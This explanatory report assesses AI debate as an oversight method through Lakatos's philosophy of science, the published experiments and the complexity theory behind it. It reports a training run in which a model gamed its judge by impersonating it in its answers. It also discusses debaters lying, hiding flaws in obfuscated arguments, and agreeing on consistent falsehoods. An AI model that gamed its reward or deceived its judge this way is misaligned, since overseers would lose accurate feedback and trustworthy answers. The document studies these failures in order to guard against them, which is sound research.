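# Is AI Debate a Progressive or a Stalling Research Programme?

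## The debate proposal and its original claims

AI debate is a proposed method for training AI systems whose work their supervisors cannot reliably check. Two systems argue about an answer in front of a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model. The judge picks a winner, and both systems learn from the verdict. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), a paper from OpenAI, introduced the method and the hypothesis that the best play in such a game yields honest answers to questions far beyond the judge's ability. Researchers have since added theorems, experiments with human and model judges and, by 2026, training runs on capable language models. How far this work supports the hypothesis, rather than merely repairing the proposal after setbacks, depends largely on what the paper originally claimed.

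### Why supervision gets hard

Supervision is easiest when a person can do the task. Someone who can label a photograph can produce examples for a system to imitate. A person who could never work out the joint movements for a robot's backflip can still recognise a good backflip, so they can rate the robot's attempts instead of demonstrating. On harder tasks ratings fail too, because an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the rater to notice. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the announcement accompanying the paper, gave the examples of an agent working on computer security and one coordinating a large fleet of industrial robots.

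In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of tuning chatbots, people score a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the scores, and the first model is trained to get high predicted scores. This training reinforces whatever raises the score, even when the ratings are wrong. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if the raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, the model learns to sound truthful, whether or not it is. Using an AI model as the rater makes ratings cheap, but persuading that model is often easier than solving the problem.

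In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on the ratings of a weaker judge model, without debate. They used competition-style mathematics, where they could check the answers. The rewards kept rising, but the share of correct answers peaked and then fell. The model began inserting commentary that impersonated the judge, and by the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of its solutions contained some. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system gains reward by exploiting errors in how its trainers assign it, and judge hacking when the error is a weakness of the judge.

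The field of scalable oversight seeks ways to supervise AI systems on tasks that the supervisor cannot do or check unaided, generally by using the systems' own abilities to help the supervisor. Debate does this by rewarding one system for finding flaws in another's answer.

### How the game works

Both debaters see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and names a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum. In the Google DeepMind version, the judge model votes eight times on each debate. If the first debater gets a fraction *r* of the votes, its reward is *r* and its opponent's is 1 − *r*, so a debater with six of the eight votes earns 0.75 and its opponent earns 0.25.

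A single model normally plays both sides, which is called self-play. Its opponent is always about as good as it is, and every improvement on one side makes the other side's task harder. Go programs taught themselves to play at a superhuman level this way.

The 2018 paper illustrates the game with a question about where to go on vacation. One debater says Alaska and the other says Bali, which is warmer, so a judge who heard nothing more might well choose Bali. The Alaska debater replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The Bali debater answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange ends when one side has no argument left that it expects to change the judge's mind.

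The debaters never raise most of what could be said about Alaska and Bali. The full case for an answer is a huge tree of points and counterpoints, and a debate follows a single path down it, towards whatever the debaters most disagree about, so the judge has to settle only the small dispute at the end. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go, where a beginner cannot assess a champion's opening move but can count the score once two champions have played the game out. They also proved a formal version of this idea, in which idealised debate lets a judge decide a far larger class of problems than the judge could check alone.

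The rules differ from those of a debating society. Neither debater has to lie, since both choose their own answers and may choose the same one. A debater can win by exposing one flaw, even if the opponent's other points stand. A debater who gives up an answer partway through loses. For example, a debater who answered Alaska and then says "Wait, no, Hawaii" has conceded that Bali beat Alaska. Without that rule, a short debate could not represent the whole tree, because a debater in trouble could always move to another branch.

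The debate is needed only during training. Afterwards, the system can state its answer without one. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post about the Google DeepMind experiments, Brown-Cohen and Kenton say explicitly that they keep only the first response and discard the rest. In their version the roles are unequal, with a proposer offering a solution and a critic attacking it.

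Many studies of debate involve no training on the verdicts. Experimenters recruit people or prompt models to argue, then check whether a judge does better after reading the arguments. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), one of the largest studies of this kind, calls this approach a proxy. In theory, debate gives accurate supervision only once training against the judge has converged, and the debaters in this study had no such training. Two years later, the research group Arcadia Alignment still found that public experiments mostly tested debate as a way of reaching better verdicts, with little work on using verdicts as a training reward. A debater that has never trained against a judge has had no chance to learn that judge's weaknesses, so a good result from such a debater leaves open the problem that debate is supposed to solve.

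"Debate" also refers to another technique, usually called "multi-agent debate", in which several models answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026), a recent example, mainly measures whether a group's final answers improve on the majority vote taken before the discussion. Unlike the 2018 proposal, this technique does not depend on a weaker judge or on one model benefiting from another's mistake. When critics find that such discussion improves reasoning no more than a simple vote over the same number of answers, their finding is therefore almost no evidence about the 2018 proposal.

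### The central claim and its conditions

The proposal's central claim is that in the debate game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Its authors present this as an empirical claim that might be true in one setting and false in another. If it is true, they hope that both debaters would tell the truth as convincingly as they can at every Nash equilibrium of the game, meaning a state in which neither debater could do better by changing strategy alone. They also hope that self-play would then find something close to such an equilibrium and stay there, and that the resulting systems would be roughly as capable as systems built with no safety measures, so developers would have no reason to avoid the method.

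Jan Leike and colleagues put the assumption slightly differently a few months later, in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018): it must be easier for the agent to tell the truth than to lie. The two versions are close, but their implications differ when the answer under attack is correct. A made-up objection to a correct answer is also a lie, and the original claim implies that refuting it should be easy, but the honest side needs another turn to do so. If the game ends with the critic's speech, the judge has to see through the objection without help, and Leike's version doesn't guarantee that the judge can.

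Much of the 2018 paper discusses why debate might fail, and most of the reasons concern the judge. People tend to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, so a debater who opens with a popular falsehood may be impossible to beat. Irving and colleagues suggest that above some threshold of judging ability, only the debaters' skill limits the method, but they do not know whether humans are above that threshold. Using panels of judges, selecting better judges, or giving judges practice might help.

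Judges may also fail to follow the argument. "AI Safety via Debate" imagines a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never studied. The debaters narrow it down to one inference, and the judge checks its logical form without knowing what the terms mean. The paper expects this to make readers uneasy, and asks whether a debater could slip in a step that only looks logical. Other questions require weighing many strands of evidence together, which is hard to do in a game that follows one line of argument. For questions that are simply too hard, the paper proposes that the judge reward a debater who admits ignorance and can defend the admission, because a successful lie could be disastrous.

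Training might go wrong even with a good judge. Both debaters could become honest and get out of practice at catching lies, so that the first one to lie again would win. Real systems will also only approximate the best play, and nothing guarantees that nearly optimal debaters are nearly honest. The paper concedes in a section heading that training a superhuman AI to be convincing "sounds dangerous!", but argues that the obvious fix, rewarding both debaters for seeming honest, is worse because they could agree on a consistent set of lies. The method therefore needs them to be opponents.

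In its announcement, OpenAI also acknowledged that debate takes more computation than training a system to answer directly, which could make it unable to compete with less safe methods that need less computation. OpenAI said debate provides a training signal for complicated goals, but other techniques would have to handle inputs that are designed to fool the system or are unlike anything in its training.

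### The digit experiment

Language models in 2018 could not hold a useful argument, so "AI Safety via Debate" tested the idea on images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network that had learned to guess the digit from a few randomly chosen non-black pixels, and it received no further training. It was right 59.4% of the time with six pixels and 48.2% with four.

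Two debaters saw the whole image. One had to argue for the true digit and the other for a false one. They took turns revealing one non-black pixel at a time until the judge had seen four or six. Neither could misreport a pixel, though the liar could pick pixels that made a 5 look like an 8. The debaters were search programs that tried 10,000 continuations before each move and had full access to the judge's responses.

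The game had two versions. In the version that was harder for the honest player, the liar never had to name a digit and won if the judge settled on any wrong digit. In the other, the liar declared its false digit at the start, and the judge compared only the two digits in dispute. To give the liar the best choice of lie, a separate game was played for each of the nine wrong digits, and the image counted as a loss for the honest player if any of the lies succeeded.

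| Pixels revealed | Judge with random pixels | Debate, lie not declared | Debate, lie declared first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The debate figures are the honest side's win rate, averaged over both move orders. Moving second was an advantage, and the honest side won only 51.0% of four-pixel games when the liar moved last and did not declare its lie. When a declared lie succeeded, it was usually a claim that the digit was an 8 or a 9. The authors attribute this to the ban on revealing black pixels, since a black spot where an 8 should have ink would have disproved the claim.

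The second-to-last column gives the fairer comparison with the unaided judge, because there the judge faces the same ten-way choice. Debate adds 11.5 points in that column with four pixels and 15 with six. People usually quote the last column, where the gain is much larger because the liar has to commit to one answer, which lets the honest debater choose pixels that count against it. This supports the part of the theory about holding debaters to a single line of argument.

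The experiment supports the rest of the proposal much less. The debaters did not learn, so it could not show whether self-play is stable. They knew more than the judge but reasoned no better, a deliberate substitution of knowledge for reasoning ability. The experiment also compared debate with random pixels, but the natural comparison is with a single adviser who picks all the pixels.

"AI Safety via Debate" also describes a website where people could play a similar game with photographs of cats and dogs. The debaters could say anything they liked, but each could reveal only one pixel that was guaranteed to be accurate. The honest side usually won in informal play, though the paper gives no figures.

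### What later studies compare and measure

Later experiments do include a single adviser. Michael and colleagues introduced this comparison and named it consultancy. One expert argues for one answer, the judge can ask questions, and nobody argues back. A coin toss decides whether the expert defends the right answer or a wrong one. They meant it as a worst case of RLHF, in which a persuasive system is wrong half the time and the rater cannot tell when. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is in much the same position as the judge in a consultancy.

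The coin toss makes consultancy easy to beat. A judge who believes everything an assigned consultant argues will be right 50% of the time, however much the consultant knows. If the consultant can choose its answer and chooses correctly 90% of the time, the same judge will be right 90% of the time. Kenton and colleagues acknowledged in their 2024 study that assigned consultancy was probably a weak baseline, and they also tested an "open" form in which the consultant picks its side. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), also dropped the requirement to argue for false answers.

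The other standard comparison is direct judging, where the judge answers or grades without help. How hard this baseline is to beat depends on the debaters' advantage over the judge. In an information gap, the debaters can see evidence that the judge cannot. Michael and colleagues used questions about science fiction stories that only the debaters had read, and in 91% of debates the judge began within five points of even odds. Almost any method that gives the judge true quotations from the story will improve on that. In a reasoning gap, the judge sees everything the debaters see, such as a mathematics problem, but is worse at working it out. The judge starts with some ability of its own, so arguments can raise its score or, if they are bad, lower it. A reasoning gap is also closer to the situation debate is meant for, because future systems are expected to differ from people in more than the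 documents they have read.

Studies also differ in whether they report the judge's accuracy or the proposer's. Judge accuracy is how often the verdict matches the truth, and proposer accuracy is how often the proposer's answer is correct, regardless of the verdict. Suppose a proposer solves 90 problems out of 100, and a critic persuades the judge to reject half of the correct solutions. Even if the judge also rejects all ten wrong ones, judge accuracy is only 55%, while proposer accuracy is still 90%. Judge accuracy can also be high when proposer accuracy is low, because a judge may catch every error of a model that keeps making them.

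Studies without training have mostly reported judge accuracy, which measures how good a reward the verdict would make. Arcadia Alignment treats proposer accuracy as the measure that matters, because people would eventually use the proposer's answer. This choice changes what counts as success. Irving and colleagues hoped both debaters would tell the truth. Brown-Cohen and Kenton liken the critic to a defence attorney who argues as hard as possible regardless of guilt, and they accept that it may lie as long as the proposer's first answer is correct and well-intentioned.

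## How to tell a progressive research programme from a degenerating one

Since 2018, researchers have changed debate's rules, roles, judges and measure of success, often because something had gone wrong. The best-known account of when such changes count as progress comes from the philosopher Imre Lakatos, in an essay in *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (Lakatos and Musgrave, 1970).

Lakatos was answering Karl Popper, who held that scientists should give up a theory when its predictions fail. Good scientists often refuse to, and Lakatos thought they were right. Astronomers knew for decades that Mercury's orbit shifted in a way that Newton's laws could not explain, but they kept Newton's theory until Einstein offered a better one. If a failed prediction is not enough reason to give up a theory, there has to be another way to tell whether scientists who keep it are being patient or stubborn.

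### Core, belt and two kinds of progress

Lakatos judged series of theories, which he called research programmes, rather than single theories. The theories in a programme share a hard core of claims that its researchers have decided not to give up. The core predicts very little by itself. To predict where Mars will be tonight, an astronomer has to combine Newton's laws of motion and gravitation with assumptions about the masses, positions and speeds of the planets. These added assumptions form the protective belt.

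When a prediction fails, logic shows only that something in the core or the belt is false. The programme's negative heuristic is the rule that researchers should then change the belt and leave the core alone. Its positive heuristic is a rough plan for developing the belt, and a good plan lets researchers do so before new data require it. Newton began with a model of one point-like planet circling a fixed sun. He knew this was wrong, because his own third law requires the planet to pull on the sun. So he let both move around their common centre of gravity, then added more planets, gave them size, and let them spin and disturb one another. He made most of these changes because of theoretical difficulties, not awkward observations.

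*Science as Successful Prediction* (Lakatos, 1970), a set of excerpts from the essay, gives the exact definitions. They apply to a series of theories in which each theory adds assumptions to the last to deal with some anomaly and keeps whatever had survived testing. The series is theoretically progressive if each new theory predicts some unexpected fact that its predecessor did not. It is empirically progressive if observation also confirms some of these predictions. A programme is progressive if it meets both conditions and degenerating otherwise. Lakatos asked for new predictions at every step but for confirmation only "intermittently", since confirmation can take decades and some luck.

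Lakatos would not count another example of something already known, such as a second white swan, as a new finding. *The neuroconnectionist research programme* (2022), which applies his criteria to the use of artificial neural networks as models of the brain, describes degenerating programmes as often confirming very similar ideas over and over.

### Prout's whole numbers

One of Lakatos's cases shows how long a programme can survive bad results. In 1815 William Prout proposed that all atoms are made of hydrogen atoms, so the atomic weight of every pure element should be a whole number. Many measured weights were not whole numbers, including chlorine's, which is about 35.5.

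Prout's followers blamed the samples, which they thought were impure. This was more than an excuse because it committed them to finding better ways of purifying chemicals, and they overthrew several accepted methods in the process. Some elements still did not fit. In 1860 the chemist Jean Stas concluded that the hypothesis had no foundation. Another chemist, Marignac, replied that Stas's experiments might be exact and the accepted methods could still be at fault. In 1886 William Crookes suggested that some atomic weights were averages. He was right, but the theories of separation that he built on the idea failed.

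All of them had assumed that chemical methods could separate any two pure elements. After 1910 Ernest Rutherford's school dropped that assumption. They found that an element can have varieties, now called isotopes, that react alike but differ in weight. Physical methods can separate these isotopes. About three-quarters of the atoms in natural chlorine have a weight of 35 and about one-quarter have a weight of 37, which gives an average of 35.5.

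Lakatos concluded that chemists never had a rational ground for eliminating Prout's programme. He admitted in a footnote that he had simplified the history. Prout himself denied that there were any anomalies and claimed that chlorine weighed exactly 36. The solution also came from a different research programme. The case therefore shows that a programme in trouble can have a true idea at its core, but it is weaker evidence that persisting with the programme is the way to discover this, and a chemist who left in 1860 for a more productive field would not obviously have made a mistake.

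The same episode helps explain the term "ad hoc", which Lakatos used for three separate faults. A change is ad hoc in the first sense if it predicts nothing new, as when someone blames impure samples but has no idea how to purify them. It is ad hoc in the second sense if it makes new predictions but none of them come true. Crookes's theories of separation seem to fit here. In the third sense, some of the new predictions come true, but the change is a patch that does not follow from the programme's plan. Lakatos's example is the formula for heat radiation that Max Planck published in 1900. It fitted the measurements, but Planck regarded it as a lucky guess and began looking for its physical meaning the same day. That search led to quantum theory, so a patch of this kind can be a good starting point, and it is much easier to defend than a change that predicts nothing or only falsehoods.

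### What counts as a new prediction

Lakatos at first used "novel facts" to mean facts that nobody knew and that no one would expect from rival programmes or common sense. His favourite example was Halley's comet, which returned in 1758 as Edmond Halley had predicted from Newton's theory.

Under this definition, the shift in Mercury's orbit would not count as a new fact for Einstein's general relativity, because astronomers had known about it for more than fifty years. Yet physicists generally took the theory's explanation of the shift as strong evidence for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) relates that Lakatos accepted an amendment from his co-author Elie Zahar, which lets a known fact count as new for a programme if no rival predicts it and nobody devised the programme's core to explain it. Einstein had been working on other problems, so the shift counts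 as new.

Zahar's version depends on what a theory was meant to explain, which can be hard to establish. John Worrall, another member of Lakatos's circle, looked instead at how the theory's makers built it. If they used a fact to choose the theory's assumptions or set its adjustable numbers, the theory's agreement with that fact is no evidence for it, because they made sure it would agree.

Worrall's version suits experiments with language models best. Suppose researchers try ten sets of instructions for the judge, find that debate beats the alternatives under one of them, and report that one. The result gives the theory almost no support, because they used it to choose the instructions. If debate also wins under the same instructions on questions the researchers had not used, that does support the theory, even if the questions are years old.

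### Feyerabend's objection and Laudan's alternative

Paul Feyerabend raised the most damaging objection in the same 1970 volume. A programme that seems to be degenerating may later recover, so the criteria are of practical use only with a time limit. But any limit would be arbitrary: "if you are permitted to wait, why not wait a little longer?" Without a limit, Feyerabend argued, the standards are a "verbal ornament". *String Theory and General Methodology; a Reciprocal Evaluation* (2009) finds the same difficulty in physics, where Lakatos's rules allow a rational defence of both giving up and carrying on.

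Lakatos replied that he was appraising programmes, not advising scientists. He held that people may rationally stay with a degenerating programme, as long as they admit its poor record and the risk they are taking. Feyerabend compared this to a police force that can call people criminals but never arrest them. Lakatos did not keep to the distinction between appraisal and advice himself, since he also thought that journals should generally refuse papers from degenerating programmes and that foundations should refuse them money. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he never produced a developed answer.

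Early verdicts can also be wrong. In 1974 Peter Urbach, working closely with Lakatos, argued that the environmentalist programme, which explained IQ differences between groups by their environments, was degenerating compared with its hereditarian rival. Thirteen years later James Flynn showed that IQ scores had risen too much between generations for heredity to explain the rise, and the environmentalist programme overtook its rival.

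The criteria still have some use despite these difficulties, but a score can only show how a programme has done so far. Whether to continue also depends on the alternatives and on how soon someone needs an answer, and the philosophy doesn't supply either.

In the 1970s, the philosopher of science Larry Laudan proposed a different measure of progress. He counted the problems a research tradition had solved, weighted by importance, and subtracted for anomalies and for conceptual problems such as inconsistency. A solution counts whether or not it involved a surprising prediction. Laudan also distinguished accepting a tradition, meaning treating it as true for practical purposes, from pursuing it, which Lakatos tended not to do. He thought scientists should accept the tradition that has solved the most so far, but could reasonably pursue a younger one that has solved less if it is solving problems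 faster. Someone could therefore think it reckless to rely on debate today and still think it deserves more funding.

The weakness of Laudan's scheme is that somebody has to decide which problems matter, and a busy programme can always generate more of them. Lakatos had noticed this when he criticised the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who set out to show how evidence supports scientific theories. Carnap solved a series of sub-problems, each arising from the one before, and ended up writing technical papers about drawing coloured balls from an urn. The work was competent but had drifted from its purpose, which Lakatos called a degenerating problem-shift.

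### From theories to methods

Lakatos wrote about theories of the world, while debate researchers are trying to build something that works. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) has already applied his ideas to this kind of work, comparing types of machine-learning model, such as deep learning, to his research programmes. Researchers committed to a type of model try to extend what it can do, and when it fails they may blame a shortage of data or computing power.

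For a method, a new version of the procedure plays the role of a new theory, and the claim that it will work somewhere the old version did not plays the role of a new prediction. A better score after a debate is not necessarily evidence that lies are hard to defend, because the judge might have improved simply by spending longer on the question. Predictions about the mechanism are therefore worth more than predictions about the score. One is that debate should lose its advantage when nobody can point out the flaw in a false answer.

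A prediction that debate will beat some alternative is also easy to satisfy if it says nothing more specific. Lakatos quotes the psychologist Paul Meehl's complaint that better experiments make physical theories harder to confirm and psychological theories easier to confirm. Physicists usually predict a particular value, so more precise measurement gives the theory more chances to fail. Psychologists often predict only that one group will score higher than another. A worthless theory gets that right about half the time, and with a large enough sample even a trivial difference will pass a statistical test. Most comparisons of debate with consultancy or direct judging test this kind of prediction, so the size of the advantage and the conditions under which it should disappear matter more than its direction.

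Researchers can also protect a method by narrowing what they claim for it. Lakatos's earlier work on mathematics gives an example. In Euler's formula, the number of a solid's corners, minus its edges, plus its faces, equals 2. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. A mathematician can save the formula by excluding the solids that break it, but each exclusion makes it cover less, and eventually it might be true only by definition. Restricting debate to the questions on which it has worked would protect it in the same way. A restriction is an advance only if it lets people predict which untried questions debate will handle well.

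### Debate's hard core and protective belt

Irving and colleagues did not describe their proposal in Lakatos's terms. In this report's own reading, the hard core of debate is the claim that two AI systems of similar ability can compete before a weaker judge under rules that make false answers harder to defend than to expose. It also includes the claim that training on the judge's verdicts under those rules will produce correct answers to questions the judge could not have settled alone.

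The belt contains everything needed to turn this into a particular experiment.

| Part of the belt | Assumption in 2018 | Changes open to researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | People judge well enough, or can learn to | Train judges, use panels, substitute a model |
| Debaters | Real systems come close to the best play | Reduce what an honest debater has to work out |
| Rules | Both sides choose answers and alternate short statements | Add turns, give the sides different roles, allow quotations |
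| Questions | One line of argument can settle the matter | Restrict the domain, divide up the question |
| Training | Self-play approaches an honest equilibrium and stays there | Change the rewards or the training procedure |

The programme has also had a positive heuristic from the start, which is to make a liar commit to something definite and to narrow the dispute until the judge can settle it. A later rule that forces an earlier or more detailed commitment follows this plan, unlike one adopted because it raised the score on one set of questions.

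The core is only the claim that suitable rules exist. No failed experiment can refute it, because someone may always find better rules. Lakatos would not have objected, since he did not expect cores to be directly testable, but it means all the evidence has to come from the record of changes to the protective belt. "AI Safety via Debate" (2018) lists many possible failures, including that judges might be biased or lose track of the argument. That foresight deserves credit, but a warning that judges might fail fits good and bad results equally well. It becomes a prediction only when someone specifies which judges will fail and on what.

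It is debatable whether the critic's honesty belongs in the core or the protective belt. "AI Safety via Debate" expressed the hope in 2018 that both debaters would be honest, whereas Brown-Cohen and Kenton require honesty only of the proposer's first answer. The core as stated above concerns correct answers, which puts the critic's honesty in the belt. A stricter reader could put it in the core and conclude that the programme has already given up part of that core.

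### What "stalling" adds

Lakatos's two categories do not cover a programme whose predictions nobody can test. Branahl (2024), in *Stagnant Lakatosian Research Programmes*, proposes a third category, with examples from fundamental physics. In a stagnant programme, outside limits prevent the experiments, so there is no basis for calling it either progressive or degenerating. The label is neutral, but Branahl is careful not to let it excuse failing programmes. It does not apply when data are plentiful and theorists cannot explain them, because in that case the theory has failed.

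Debate was stagnant in this sense when it began, because language models could not argue well enough to test it. That limit has now largely gone, but debate is still hard to test because it is meant for questions whose answers the supervisors have no other way to check. On those questions, an experimenter can't easily tell whether debate worked, so researchers have to use stand-ins with known answers, or questions that someone can settle later. "Stalling" is a fair word for a programme whose important predictions go untested. The delay counts against the programme if researchers could have run the experiments and ran easier ones instead, but it is neutral if the experiments were impossible.

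Five questions follow for any theorem, protocol or experiment in the debate literature:

1. Does it predict something that earlier versions of debate, rival methods and common sense did not?
2. Did a test that could have gone the other way confirm the prediction, using results that played no part in designing the method?
3. Does the change follow from the plan of forcing commitments and narrowing disputes, or is it a patch for one bad result?
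4. Does it bring researchers closer to training systems that answer correctly where the judge cannot check, or does it solve a problem that only debate research created?
5. If the decisive test is missing, what prevented anyone from running it?

The first two questions matter most for deciding whether the programme is progressive. A theorem can do well on the first and third and still leave the second unanswered, because a proof shows only what follows from its assumptions. Experiments are needed to show whether real judges and debaters satisfy those assumptions. The fourth applies Lakatos's complaint about Carnap, and it can count against work that is correct, original and well tested.

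## What has been proved about debate

Besides running the digit experiment, Irving and colleagues worked out what debate would achieve if both sides played perfectly. They used complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by how much time and memory a computer needs to solve them. Complexity theorists had long studied weak checkers who question powerful but untrustworthy "provers", and a person supervising a more capable AI system is in a similar position.

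The theory models the judge as a fast but limited algorithm. It runs in polynomial time, which means that the number of steps it takes on a question of length *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*². When *n* is 100, *n*² is 10,000, while 2ⁿ, which grows exponentially, has 31 digits. In later papers the judge can also consult human judgement, which is modelled as an oracle, a black box that answers every question but whose workings nobody can inspect. A protocol, or set of rules for the debate, counts as good if the debater with the true answer can win by playing honestly, whatever the opponent does.

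### Debate and PSPACE

Without help, a polynomial-time judge can answer the questions in a class called P. If one system may supply a hint, the judge can answer those in NP, where solutions are easy to check even if they are hard to find, as in a very large sudoku. A second system that replies to the hint takes the judge further. Write *H* for the judge, *q* for the question, *x* for the first statement and *y* for the reply. The answer is "yes" if

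∃*x* ∀*y*: *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1,

that is, if there is some opening statement that convinces the judge whatever the opponent replies. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every" to the formula.

Irving and colleagues proved that if the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfect play by the debaters lets the judge decide every problem in PSPACE. This class contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponentially many steps. One example is working out perfect play in a version of Go with a limit on the number of turns. In the two-sentence proof, a textbook theorem turns any PSPACE problem into a formula of the kind above, and one debater then chooses the *x*'s while the other chooses the *y*'s.

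The 2018 proposal for AI debate built on older mathematics. Its new idea was to treat the two debaters as AI systems in training and the judge as the source of their reward. The idea of all-powerful provers persuading a polynomial-time judge goes back to work from 1981, according to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), and theorists still study "debate systems" without reference to AI. *Constant-Coin Complete-Information Debates for P with Arbitrarily Small Strong Error* (Gezer, 2026) shows that a judge with a fixed amount of memory and a fixed number of coin tosses can decide any problem in P by following an argument between a prover and a refuter.

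### A million steps in twenty rounds

Suppose a proposer claims that a program with a million steps ends by printing "yes", and a critic disagrees. The judge has time to check only one step. The proposer states what is in the computer's memory after step 500,000, and the critic, who has also run the program, compares this with its own record. If the stated memory is wrong, the proposer made an error in the first half, so the critic picks that half. If it is right, the error must be in the second half, so the critic picks that one. They then repeat the process on the chosen half, with the proposer stating the memory at its midpoint.

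Suppose the proposer's account first departs from the truth at step 700,000. It is right at step 500,000, wrong at 750,000, right at 625,000 and 687,500, and wrong at 718,750. Each check halves the range that contains the first false step. Since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, 20 rounds narrow a million steps to one, and doubling the length of the program adds only one round. The claimed memory is correct before the remaining step and false after it, so the judge runs that step and sees the lie. The critic can't defeat an honest proposer, because every step it could pick will check out.

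Irving and colleagues use a similar game to count the primes below a huge number. The proposer gives the total and the count for the lower half, the critic says which half's count is wrong, and they repeat this on that half. After *n* rounds, the judge only has to check whether a single *n*-bit number is prime. For 300-bit numbers, the game takes 300 rounds, but the debaters would need to know the exact counts. The fastest method the paper cites for this takes about 2¹⁵⁰ steps, or about three billion times the age of the universe at a billion billion steps a second.

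The theorem covers such cases because it gives the debaters unlimited computing power. It also assumes a judge who never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues stated both simplifications and described their complexity results as only analogies. The assumption of unlimited computing power hides a serious difficulty. A liar with limited computing power may be able to build an obfuscated argument, which contains a flaw that an equally limited opponent cannot find.

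### Why there are two debaters

The judge may not need two provers. Adi Shamir proved in a 1992 paper that a judge can verify any PSPACE answer by questioning one untrusted prover. His method rewrites the problem as a polynomial and tests the prover's claims about it at random points, so it needs an exact mathematical description of the problem, which nobody has for a question like how a reader will understand a clause in a contract.

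Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that Shamir's theorem is false for computations that can consult a black box, or oracle. The halving game still works, because the judge can ask a person when the disputed step is a human judgement. Competition between the provers makes up for the mathematical structure that human judgement lacks. However, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, show that one prover can be enough when a few wrong answers from the oracle would not change the result.

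### Debaters with limited computing power

The 2023 paper also does away with the unlimited honest debater. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a debate doubly efficient when the honest side runs in polynomial time and the judge does much less work than that. Their protocols have to meet two conditions, for some fixed probabilities *c* above one half and *s* below it:

- If the true answer is "yes", an honest proposer persuades the judge with probability at least *c*, whatever the critic does.
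- If the true answer is "no", an honest critic keeps the probability that the judge says "yes" down to *s* or less, whatever the proposer does.

The time limit applies only to the honest side, which must win more often than not even against a liar with unlimited computing power. This requirement makes precise the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

When no step involves chance, the halving game already meets this definition, with *c* = 1 and *s* = 0. In the million-step example, each honest debater runs the program about once, and the judge reads about 20 descriptions of the computer's memory and asks a person at most one question. However, the range of problems is smaller, because the honest side has to be able to carry out the whole computation, which rules out the 300-bit prime count. The remaining problems are those where a person with enough time could check the answer by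 reading the full argument for it. Debate makes that check practical, but the theorem does not cover answers whose justification no person could follow even one step at a time.

### Cross-examination and chance

If the program uses a lot of memory, reading even 20 descriptions of that memory is hard work. Cross-examination avoids this. The proposer writes out the entire record of the computation, the critic names one entry it considers wrong, and the judge looks only at that entry and the few others it depends on. The participants may also question fresh copies of a debater, which for a language model means running it again without the earlier messages. A copy that cannot see the debater's earlier answers cannot adjust its own to match them, so a lying debater will find it harder to stay consistent.

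Barnes, Christiano and colleagues developed the technique at OpenAI in late 2019 and described it in *Writeup*. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, the technique extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class of problems whose solutions can be exponentially long. The judge sees only the debaters' answers about small parts of such a solution.

Human judgement also varies. If ten people consider whether a study has a serious flaw, perhaps seven will say yes. The halving game fails when steps involve chance, because a liar can choose the luck. If a simulated coin comes up heads a thousand times in a row, each toss looks fine by itself, yet the whole sequence is practically impossible. Irving and colleagues left this problem open. The protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues solves it by taking the choice of luck away from the debaters. Each step of the computation gets one round:

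1. The proposer states the probability that the step will come out as "yes", given the steps so far.
2. Each debater asks a fresh copy of the other for a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two numbers and keep only the part after the decimal point. The result is random as long as one of the numbers was.
3. If the result is no greater than the stated probability, the step counts as "yes". Otherwise it counts as "no".
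4. The critic can stop the debate if it thinks the stated probability is wrong. The judge then puts this one step to the oracle many times. If the share of "yes" answers is too far from the stated probability, the critic wins, and if not, the proposer wins.
5. If the critic never objects, the outcome of the last step is the verdict.

The paper's example is an AI system that reviews the evidence on whether caffeine helps students learn and is told to leave out studies with clear flaws. The proposer says there is a 75% chance that a person would find a clear flaw in a particular study. Suppose the two random numbers are 0.62 and 0.81. They add up to 1.43, and dropping the whole number leaves 0.43. This is below 0.75, so the review leaves the study out. If the critic thinks 75% is too high, it objects, and human raters look at that study without having to read the rest of the review.

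Small errors in the stated probabilities could still add up over a long computation. The proof therefore requires a limit, *K*, on how sensitive the result is to them. If each of the oracle's probabilities changes by at most some small amount, the probability of the final answer must change by less than *K* times that amount. In a computation of *T* steps, *K* can be as large as roughly *T*. The number of human answers the judge needs grows with *K*², so debate saves human work only when *K* is well below the square root of *T*. For a million steps, *K* must be well below 1,000.

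Under this condition, an honest proposer with a true claim wins at least three-fifths of the time, and a proposer with a false claim wins at most two-fifths. Repeating the debate widens this gap, so the majority verdict of 101 independent debates would be right about 98% of the time. The authors also wrote a slightly different version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

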